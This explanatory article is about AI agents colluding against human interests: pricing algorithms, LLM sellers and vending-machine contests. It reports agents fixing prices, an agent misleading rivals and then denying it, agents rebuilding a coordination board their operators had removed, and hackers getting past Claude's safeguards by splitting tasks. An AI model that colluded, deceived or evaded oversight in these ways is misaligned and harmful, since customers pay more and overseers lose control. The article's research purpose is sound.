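# AI systems that cooperate with one another against human interests

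## What it means for AI systems to cooperate against human interests

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act as well as answer questions. It may run programs, send messages, set prices or place orders. As businesses deploy more agents, the agents increasingly have to deal with one another. Much of what they do together is useful, but researchers in AI safety, economics and competition law also study how agents might cooperate in ways that harm people, even when their owners deploy them as rivals. This is usually called AI collusion.

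At full strength, the claim has four premises:

1. Agents come to share an interest that differs from people's.
2. They can coordinate on that interest.
3. Their coordination survives attempts to break it.
4. The result entrenches their position: those who want to reverse the arrangement can no longer do so at a cost they can bear.

Each premise depends on the earlier ones, but evidence for an early premise does not count as evidence for the later ones. For example, two pricing programs that keep prices up for a month have coordinated on a common interest but have not entrenched anything.

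An agent has an interest in an outcome if that outcome scores better on the objective the agent pursues, whether or not the agent feels or wants anything. Agents share an interest when the same change would raise each agent's score.

### Instances, principals and alignment

A company can run thousands of copies of one trained model at the same time, and each running copy is called an instance. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent can have several. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users of those products. It also provides for one instance to direct others as their principal, and for two instances to negotiate against each other on behalf of different people. Knowing that two agents run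 on the same model therefore does not show whom either one is acting for.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals intend, within the limits they set. It does not cover how the system affects anyone else. A pricing agent that earns its owner more by keeping prices high may do exactly what its owner intends and still be bad for every customer.

### Three ways a group of agents can fail

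Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, with or without communication. Whether coordination is good or bad depends on what people wanted from the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, classifies group failures by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree.

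| Failure | What people wanted | The agents' objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Cooperation | The same | A driving model trained on US rules and one trained on Indian rules pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Cooperation | Different but overlapping | Agents that fish a shared lake take so much that the stock collapses |
| Collusion | Competition or independence | Usually overlapping, sometimes the same | Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raise margins at drivers' expense |

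In the driving experiment, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the national training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect this sort of miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from differences between what the agents pursue and what people want, and more capable agents may do more damage.

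Collusion among AI agents is cooperation that harms people outside the group, in a setting where people meant the agents to compete, check one another or work separately. Older definitions usually also require secrecy, and often a broken law or rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that both requirements fit AI badly, because it is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm and existing law may not cover what the algorithm does. The problem extends well beyond markets, since several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on one system to oversee another, and they fail if the two collude.

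Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate to reach an agreement, and tacit when they only watch and respond to one another's behaviour. This distinction is less clear for software agents than for company directors, because agents may communicate in ways that people would not recognise as communication.

### How rivals can compete and collude at once

Agents built to beat one another can still gain by cooperating, as a small market shows. Two sellers buy the same item at 10 and face 100 buyers, each of whom will pay up to 20 and takes the cheaper offer. At equal prices the buyers split evenly. If both sellers charge 20, each earns 500 a round. If one drops to 19.99, it takes every buyer and earns 999. The rival then cuts its price too, and the undercutting continues until both charge a cent or two above cost and earn almost nothing. This is the competitive price, at which no seller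 can earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others keep theirs.

The two sellers compete for the same buyers, but both benefit from high prices. If each expects to face the other again and expects it to respond to any price cut, keeping the price at 20 is more profitable. A seller earns 1,500 from three rounds at that price, but about 1,000 if it cuts its price once and a price war follows. As a result, the buyers pay roughly 1,000 more per round than they would under competition.

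Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market of this type with language models as the sellers. Between three and eight agents faced identical wholesale prices, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by the third round. One agent argued in the opening round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the experimenters removed direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with equal costs also end up at equal prices under competition. A price that stays above the competitive level because each seller watches the others and responds is better evidence.

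When AI agents fix prices in a market, their shared interest is also their owners' interest, and customers lose. "Against human interests" then means against some people and in favour of others, as with any cartel. In a more alarming version of the claim, agents coordinate against everyone, including their own principals. Price-fixing is some evidence that agents are able to coordinate, but very little evidence that they would have a motive to do so against everyone.

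### What would make it last

Agreements among rivals are often fragile, because each member can gain by cheating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on the economics of cartels to list the conditions under which collusion holds. The group is small and meets repeatedly, its members can see one another's moves, and the gains are large and obvious. Newcomers find it hard to enter, members can detect and punish cheating, and outsiders such as regulators and auditors monitor the group poorly. If one of these conditions fails, the arrangement may collapse. For example, three French mobile operators jointly avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012, and the three then launched cheap brands of their own.

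Eric Drexler, a long-standing critic of the view that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude, builds on the same fragility in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion gets harder as the parties' knowledge, capabilities and roles become more diverse and more adversarial, and that developers can easily bring this about by having some systems audit, attack or compete with others. But many agents in use descend from a handful of models, so developers would have to create the diversity deliberately. Agents with quite different objectives can also both do better by cooperating, unless their objectives are strictly opposed, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues judge such situations to be fairly rare in practice. They also found very few studies of whether the proposed oversight schemes withstand collusion, so Drexler's argument is plausible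 but largely untested.

Evidence on persistence is also thin. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) examines a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents with no sanctioned way to coordinate improvised a message board. The agents re-established the board after OpenAI cleared it, but according to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI had cleared it without detecting what it was.

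Entrenchment has the least evidence behind it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that if agents come to rely on one another for their tasks, they might act together to keep the group running, even when no single agent shows any tendency to preserve itself. They call this area speculative and offer no case of it among advanced AI agents. An arrangement could also become entrenched in a more ordinary way, without any resistance from the agents, if people come to depend on it so much that undoing it would cause more disruption than they could bear.

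### Two hard cases at the boundary

Agents sometimes cooperate to do harm because a principal told them to. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. As Anderson recounts, the group got past the model's safeguards by having Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and then having other instances carry them out. The agents' coordination harmed people, but the hackers intended it and it served their purpose, so this is misuse of a cooperating group, not collusion. The same is true when a shop owner orders a pricing agent to fix prices with the shop next door, because the owners have formed the cartel and are using the software to carry it out.

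The line is harder to draw when the instruction is vague or the temptation doesn't come from the principal. An owner who asks only for maximum profit has neither ordered collusion nor forbidden it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents a secret tool that would work only if both partners consented. Agents refused when the offer carried an explicit ethical warning, but a real attacker would have no reason to include one. Cooperation in cases like these counts as collusion, because the setting called for competition and no principal asked for anything else.

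Copies of the same model raise a different difficulty because they can act alike without coordinating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", though none was following another. Such uniformity can do damage. In a separate Anthropic experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. The agents were acting alike rather than cooperating, and they were themselves worse off as a result.

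Instances of the same model do not always work toward the same goal. Anthropic gave three instances of one model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The instances mistook one another for saboteurs, locked each other's accounts and wrote programs to stop each other's work. Some runs ended in a truce.

A useful test for coordination is whether an agent would have acted differently had it expected the others to act differently. If it would have acted the same way regardless, its behavior only resembles theirs. The test can be hard to apply, because an agent might reason that its copies will reach whatever conclusion it reaches, and cooperate for that reason alone. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. Copies that reasoned this way could keep prices high without exchanging messages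 or even looking at one another's prices.

Cooperation alone does not show that AI systems are working against human interests. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in open-source software. The agents built their own tools, specialised, and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter of the computation. Only 12 flaws were found in both searches, so the group found many that the separate agents had missed. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing such teamwork from collusion the boundary problem, and consider it unsolved. A forum or a habit of sharing results looks much the same in both cases.

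### Four questions for any case

A test of one agent on its own can miss all of this, because a lone seller has no rival to match. The underlying issue is whether a property that holds for each agent also holds for the group they form. Hammond and colleagues complained in early 2025 that developers tested their systems in isolation. In August 2026 Anderson found that system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, still contained almost no tests of agents in groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents working together among its research priorities, and describes safety practice for multi-agent systems as still under study.

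Since cooperation can be helpful, harmful or only apparent, each reported case needs an answer to four questions.

- **Who is harmed, and how?** If nobody outside the group loses anything, the agents have merely worked together. Where somebody does, it matters whether the losers are customers, the public or the agents' own principals.
- **How did the agents coordinate?** They may have exchanged messages or only watched one another. They may also have acted alike because they were copies, and then a ban on communication would change nothing.
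- **Would one agent alone have done it?** If so, the fault lies in the single agent, and the group has at most multiplied it.
- **What ended it, or could end it?** An arrangement that collapses when a new competitor arrives or an operator closes a channel is a much smaller problem than one that re-forms, or one that people can no longer afford to stop.

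## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

### Why high prices can last without an agreement

In the earlier example of two sellers, a price of 20 could last without any agreement because a seller who undercut it would have lost later profits. Economists model such a market as a repeated game, in which the same sellers set prices round after round and can see what the others charged in earlier rounds.

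Suppose that n sellers offer the same item at the same cost, and that buyers always take the cheapest offer. If every seller charges the monopoly price, each earns M/n a round, where M is the monopoly profit. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent takes all the buyers and earns almost M, but only for one round, because from then on the others charge no more than cost and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this response a grim trigger.

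Whether cheating pays depends on how much a seller values later profits. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a round later. It is lower when rounds are far apart or when the market may disappear before the next one. Keeping to the high price is worth

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)),

while cheating is worth M. The high price therefore holds if M / (n(1 − δ)) is at least M, which simplifies to

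δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high, four need 0.75 and eight need 0.875. Each extra seller reduces the share of the high-price profit that a seller gives up by cheating, but not the profit it makes from cheating.

Sellers that reprice often meet this condition easily. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a seller that changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, which would be enough for a thousand sellers. But the calculation assumes that everyone sees a price cut immediately and that the game has no known end. In a known last round, sellers can't be punished later for cutting prices, so they all do, which leaves them no reason to keep prices high in the round before it either.

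The calculation also shows only that high prices can last once every seller expects them. Always charging the competitive price is just as stable, so sellers who do not communicate still need some way to arrive at the high price.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Most of the current debate about pricing software goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. Computer scientists had run similar simulations since at least 2008, but had mostly studied the prices rather than the strategies behind them. Since 2020, researchers have repeated the experiment, disputed its interpretation, looked for the same effect in a real market and replaced the programs with language models.

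The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table with a row for every situation it could face and a column for every price it could charge. It had 15 prices to choose from and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous round, so the table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total discounted profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation.

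After every round, the program revised the one cell it had just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight of new evidence. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best cell in the next situation holds 6. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. The estimate rises despite the small profit because the price led to a promising situation. A program can therefore come to favour a price that earns less now but more later.

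Each program sometimes charged a random price, because if it had always chosen the price with the highest estimate, it would never have tested the others. In the main experiment, it chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. The programs started with no information about how demand worked or the possible profit from cooperating.

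The two sellers each had a cost of 1 per unit and sold similar but not identical products, so the seller with the higher price lost only some of its buyers. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The allowed prices ran from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. A seller that undercut the other could not take the whole market, and a price war still left some profit, so the arithmetic differs a little from the simple case above. A grim trigger would have sustained the monopoly price at discount factors of about 0.4 or higher.

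Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is the profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competition and monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain measures where a seller's profit falls on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). In this market each seller earns about 0.22 a round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so an average profit of 0.32 is a profit gain of about 0.85.

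Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original code into another programming language and obtained the same range. In the sessions where both programs settled on one price, the most common price was 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive level.

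In the main experiment the gain was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2013 review of laboratory experiments with people, which found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. Some later experiments found more collusion. The programs did worst when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 60 per cent, and price cuts were often profitable.

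### The forced price cut

High prices alone did not show that the programs had learned to collude. A program may also charge a high price because it never discovered that a lower one would earn more. Many economists therefore call it collusion only when sellers reward high prices and punish low ones, so that cutting the price is unprofitable.

To test for this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had settled and forced one to undercut the other for a single round, then let both return to their learned strategies. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by lowering its own price about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95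 per cent of cases.

This is milder than a grim trigger, which would not have survived the learning process. Both programs were trying random prices, so one would soon have cut its price by accident, and the two would have been stuck in a price war.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues regard this as evidence of punishment, because prices that were only drifting back to their resting point would not be expected to move further away first. They also tested programs for which punishment could not work. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price, stayed close to the competitive level. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent. The gain rose slightly again at still lower values, which the theory does not predict.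 They attribute this rise to a side effect on learning.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market is in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so researchers and rivals' software can both follow each station's prices closely.

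No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article with the same title as the study. For each station, the team looked for the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often it changed prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

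Adopters might also have differed from other stations in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. When a brand's head office promotes the software, its stations are more likely to adopt it for reasons that should be unrelated to local conditions.

By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale cost, by about 15 per cent on average. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three measures instead of four and put the average at 9 per cent. The effect depended heavily on the competition nearby:

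| Stations in the local market | Which adopted | Change in margin | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change | 2021 draft |
| Two | One of them | No change | 2021 draft |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% | 2021 draft |
| Two or three | All | Up almost 40% | Final study |

Margins rose, at drivers' expense, only where the programs competed with each other. They did not change when only one of two competing stations adopted the software. Stations without competitors did not gain either, though they should have if the software raised margins only by predicting demand better.

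In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match every cut has little reason to make one, so drivers gain little from such a market.

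The study cannot show that the programs taught themselves to do this. A rule written by a programmer to match price cuts would look much the same in the data. The researchers also could not see which software each station used. If two neighbours bought the same product, the supplier might have been coordinating their prices, rather than two independent programs learning to respond to each other. Because the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing, a brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason could look like an adopter. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

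Germany has since restricted how stations may change their prices. Stations had been changing them more than 20 times a day, but since 1 April 2026 they may raise prices only once a day, at noon, and cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre in the first two weeks, with no clear change for diesel. The rule applied to every station at once, so the study had no comparison group, and it took effect during an energy crisis. The rise in margins also faded over the period. Still, the early figures give no sign that less frequent price rises reduce margins. Jung and colleagues note that the rule may even help stations coordinate, because it makes prices more predictable.

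### Slow learning and identical programs

One objection to the 2020 experiment is that the programs learned far too slowly to matter. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if each round lasted five minutes. Q-learning is slow because it revises a single cell of its table at a time and has to visit each cell repeatedly.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that a company would train its software in simulation before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people hand their pricing over to a program, used a pre-trained program for this reason. But programs trained this way have learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired settled programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85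 to about 20 per cent. As the programs continued to learn, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test with learning switched off. Their index, calculated like the profit gain but from prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 across 2,000 new pairings, so almost nothing the programs had learned carried over to a new rival. A company that trained its program in simulation would still have to let it learn at real prices for tens of thousands of rounds before high prices returned.

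Newer methods may shorten the learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs built on neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. The one-year delay in Germany also suggests that commercial software might need much less than eight years, if learning caused the delay.

A second objection is that the experiment paired two programs of the same kind, and identical programs can end up at high prices for a trivial reason. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Hansen and colleagues on identical programs with no randomness. These programs always try the same price at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other.

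The Q-learning programs tried random prices independently, so this explanation does not fit them exactly. They also kept most of their profit gain when the sellers were unequal. The gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. But both sellers still learned by the same method, and Calvano and colleagues list mixed methods as an open question. The objection may not be very reassuring for real markets, since competing shops can buy the same software. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), Cao and Hu have shown that sellers can end up charging more than the competitive price because they share one AI model.

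### Punishment or poor exploration

Other critics accept that the programs keep prices high but doubt that punishment is the reason. In the 2008 simulations, programs that had no memory or ignored the future kept prices even higher than programs that could punish. Later, Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs price competitively if they can work out what other prices would have earned. This suggests that at least some high prices come from programs that never learn that undercutting is profitable.

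Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the explanation on 1,024 settled pairs of programs. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, as Epivent and Lambin had done before them, and the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. But a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the expected price, so this result alone is not conclusive.

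Their main argument is that a return to high prices after a price cut is little evidence of punishment. With learning off, the two previous prices completely determine the next two, and in 89 per cent of the pairs of programs, all 225 possible combinations of previous prices led back to the same price or cycle of prices. These pairs would therefore have returned after any price change. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result in 92 per cent of their sessions, but took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

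Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each program with a hand-written rival that started at a high price and would switch to competitive prices for ever if undercut. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it and lost the high price. Programs that had learned that undercutting is punished would probably have avoided this, though they had also never been trained against this rival.

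The most important point is whether cheating would have been profitable, since a cartel doesn't hold together if cheating is profitable even after punishment. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated that the best possible plan against each partner, which could include repeated cuts, would raise profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have done better. Calvano and colleagues had put the loss from imperfect strategies at 0.2 per cent, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as covering a single change of price followed by a return to the old strategy.

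Some of the gap may reflect shorter training. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained a smaller but still substantial 10.4 per cent. The size of the table was not the obstacle, because hand-written punishment strategies fitted into the same 225 rows.

The more convincing explanation for the high prices in this market is therefore that neither program ever tried the plan that would have been profitable. This explanation may not apply more widely, since the tests covered only one learning method and one simulated market. The number of allowed prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, their index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. However, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices.

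Buyers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the programs do not threaten each other, regulators cannot bring prices down by banning threats. A new competitor or a retrained program would break the arrangement, at least until the programs learned to coordinate again.

### High prices without any threat

Programs that optimise well can also keep prices high, even if they cannot make threats. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this in 2024, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* described the result in October 2025.

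Hartline, Long and Zhang showed in 2024 that when two sellers set prices with no-swap-regret learning algorithms, prices end up at the competitive level. A seller has regret if charging a single price throughout would have earned it more than the prices it actually charged. A no-regret algorithm makes this shortfall vanish over time. A no-swap-regret algorithm also ensures that the seller could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another.

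Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a market in which only the first of two sellers uses a pricing program that learns. The second picks its price at random each round, using fixed probabilities. It never reacts to the first seller's prices, so it cannot make threats. The researchers proved that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing completely at random, both sellers make at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit. The proven fraction is small, but in their numerical results the average price was at least about 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

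A simplified example shows how this can happen. One buyer will pay up to 1, the item costs nothing to make, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller charges the full 1 in 37 per cent of rounds and a random price between 0.37 and 1 in the rest. Across all rounds, its price exceeds any given p in this range with probability 0.37/p. If the first seller charges p, it therefore earns p × 0.37/p, or 0.37, on average, whichever p in the range it picks. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities can make a price just under 1 the first seller's best choice, and its learning algorithm moves to that price.

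The first seller then makes the sale whenever the second charges 1, and earns about 0.37 a round. The second undercuts it in the remaining rounds, at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns about 0.37 a round. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero. The first seller cannot earn more by choosing another price. In the full model, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm if the first uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the second chooses its probabilities well.

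Cruder methods can also keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines firms that try random prices for a while, estimate demand as if they had no competitors, and then charge the price that looks most profitable. Ignoring rivals can make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and prices can settle above the competitive level even if no firm punishes rivals for undercutting it.

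Researchers disagree about whether such outcomes are collusion. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that collusion requires two parties, so a single seller must always be able to refuse, and that the case with one fixed random strategy does not qualify. He would allow only no-swap-regret algorithms, and he and his colleagues have a way to test for that property without seeing the code. Aaron Roth, who worked on the proof, has no remedy. He points out that a fixed pricing strategy may simply be naive, which has never been illegal. Hartline concedes that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when a permitted algorithm competes with a human seller.

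## Language models that fix prices when set to compete

A Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice before it prices well, so few shops could use one. A language model has already learned from large amounts of text, so it can start as soon as the owner describes the job in a paragraph. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such models also keep prices high when they compete.

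### How the wording of a prompt changed prices

The researchers reused the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, which has two sellers, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. A separate agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 rounds. Each agent received its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It had no formula for demand and no way to send messages, and its prompt did not mention that the rival might be a program.

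Every prompt instructed the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority, then ended in one of two ways. The cautious version included an instruction to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The undercutting version allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a statement that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

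Fish and colleagues ran each version of the prompt 21 times, and both kept prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and sellers made a little over half of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought them. With the cautious version, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Ignorance does not explain the difference, because agents with the cautious prompt consistently said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more.

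An owner could hardly guess which of these prompts would cost customers more, and asking the model would not help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

Fish and colleagues also tried to weaken the effect by adding to the undercutting prompt that profit now is better than profit later. In theory, sellers who care less about later profits should find it harder to keep prices high. Over 12 runs, however, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times more likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, makes the model give the future more weight.

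### Whether the agents punish price cuts

Unlike Q-learning programs, which produce only a table of numbers, these agents wrote down their plans. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these sentences affected the prices the agents chose. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again.

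The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why opposite sentences moved prices in opposite directions. The plans therefore influence prices, though the effect is small and few plans mention price wars.

The evidence that agents retaliate is weaker. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, the agent's own price in the next round was about 0.01 lower with the cautious prompt and only about 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but a response this mild would probably not make undercutting unprofitable. The Q-learning programs also failed to make undercutting unprofitable when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined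 them.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) rebuilt these agents and searched their final plans for a rule to match any lower price the rival set, which would discourage undercutting. The rule appeared in 9 of 16 plans by agents running on the newer GPT-5.2, and in 3 of 12 by a short-sighted control version. Two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, included it in 6 of 40 and 2 of 32 plans, respectively. Of eight sessions, two settled at cartel-like prices, one above the monopoly price, and two at low prices. In two others, prices were still falling after 100 rounds, and in the last, the sellers ended up charging different prices.

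In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, a more capable model than GPT-4, using the cautious prompt. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level, though profits were lower than with GPT-4.

The prices an agent sets depend on the information it receives as well as its instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compared several ways of setting up pricing agents and found that some led to prices near the monopoly level and others to the competitive price. In the competitive set-ups, agents saw their rivals' prices and a summary of past prices. This result is surprising because sellers who can monitor one another usually find it easier to collude. The summary may have left out details that agents would need to follow a rival's price changes.

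### Agents that can send messages

In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel soon agreed on price floors. The agent that warned against a price war in its opening message also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". It was proposing to divide the market, another standard cartel practice.

Anthropic doesn't say how far prices were above the wholesale cost of 10 when the agents had no communication channel and only matched one another's prices, so it is hard to tell how much buyers lost, if anything.

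Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, which can eliminate ordinary competition. Similarity can also destroy cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

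Agents have also tried to fix prices in auctions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes messages between AI sellers. One seller, which ran on the model DeepSeek R1 and had a cost of 65, proposed a minimum price of 66 and added, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain." Another insisted on a strict rotation. An analyst gave these messages the top score for illegality, so they are extreme examples and don't show how often agents write such things.

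Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two bidders exchanged no messages and placed the same value on an item, and the higher bid won. Competition should push both bids up to about the full value. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt included a phrase saying that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 per cent when the phrase was instead that higher bids win more often. The seller bears the loss when bids are low.

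### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has run the longest of these contests. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent manages a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents can email one another, see one another's prices, trade money and stock, and buy from outside suppliers. The prompt included a threat to shut down unprofitable agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*, which quotes Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

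*Emergent Misaligned Communication* separates agreements about buying from agreements about selling because some cooperation in this market is harmless. Two agents that pool an order to meet a supplier's minimum may reduce their costs without hurting any customer, but two that agree on the price of a drink make customers pay more.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, formed a cartel, that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the agent congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it, which suggests that it cooperated only when doing so was profitable.

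Such agreements can fail quickly. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a July 2026 contest in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 sold drinks they had bought at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Sol had a strong incentive to undercut the other machines. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine, so Sol could take nearly all the sales by cutting its price by a cent a bottle, until the others responded.

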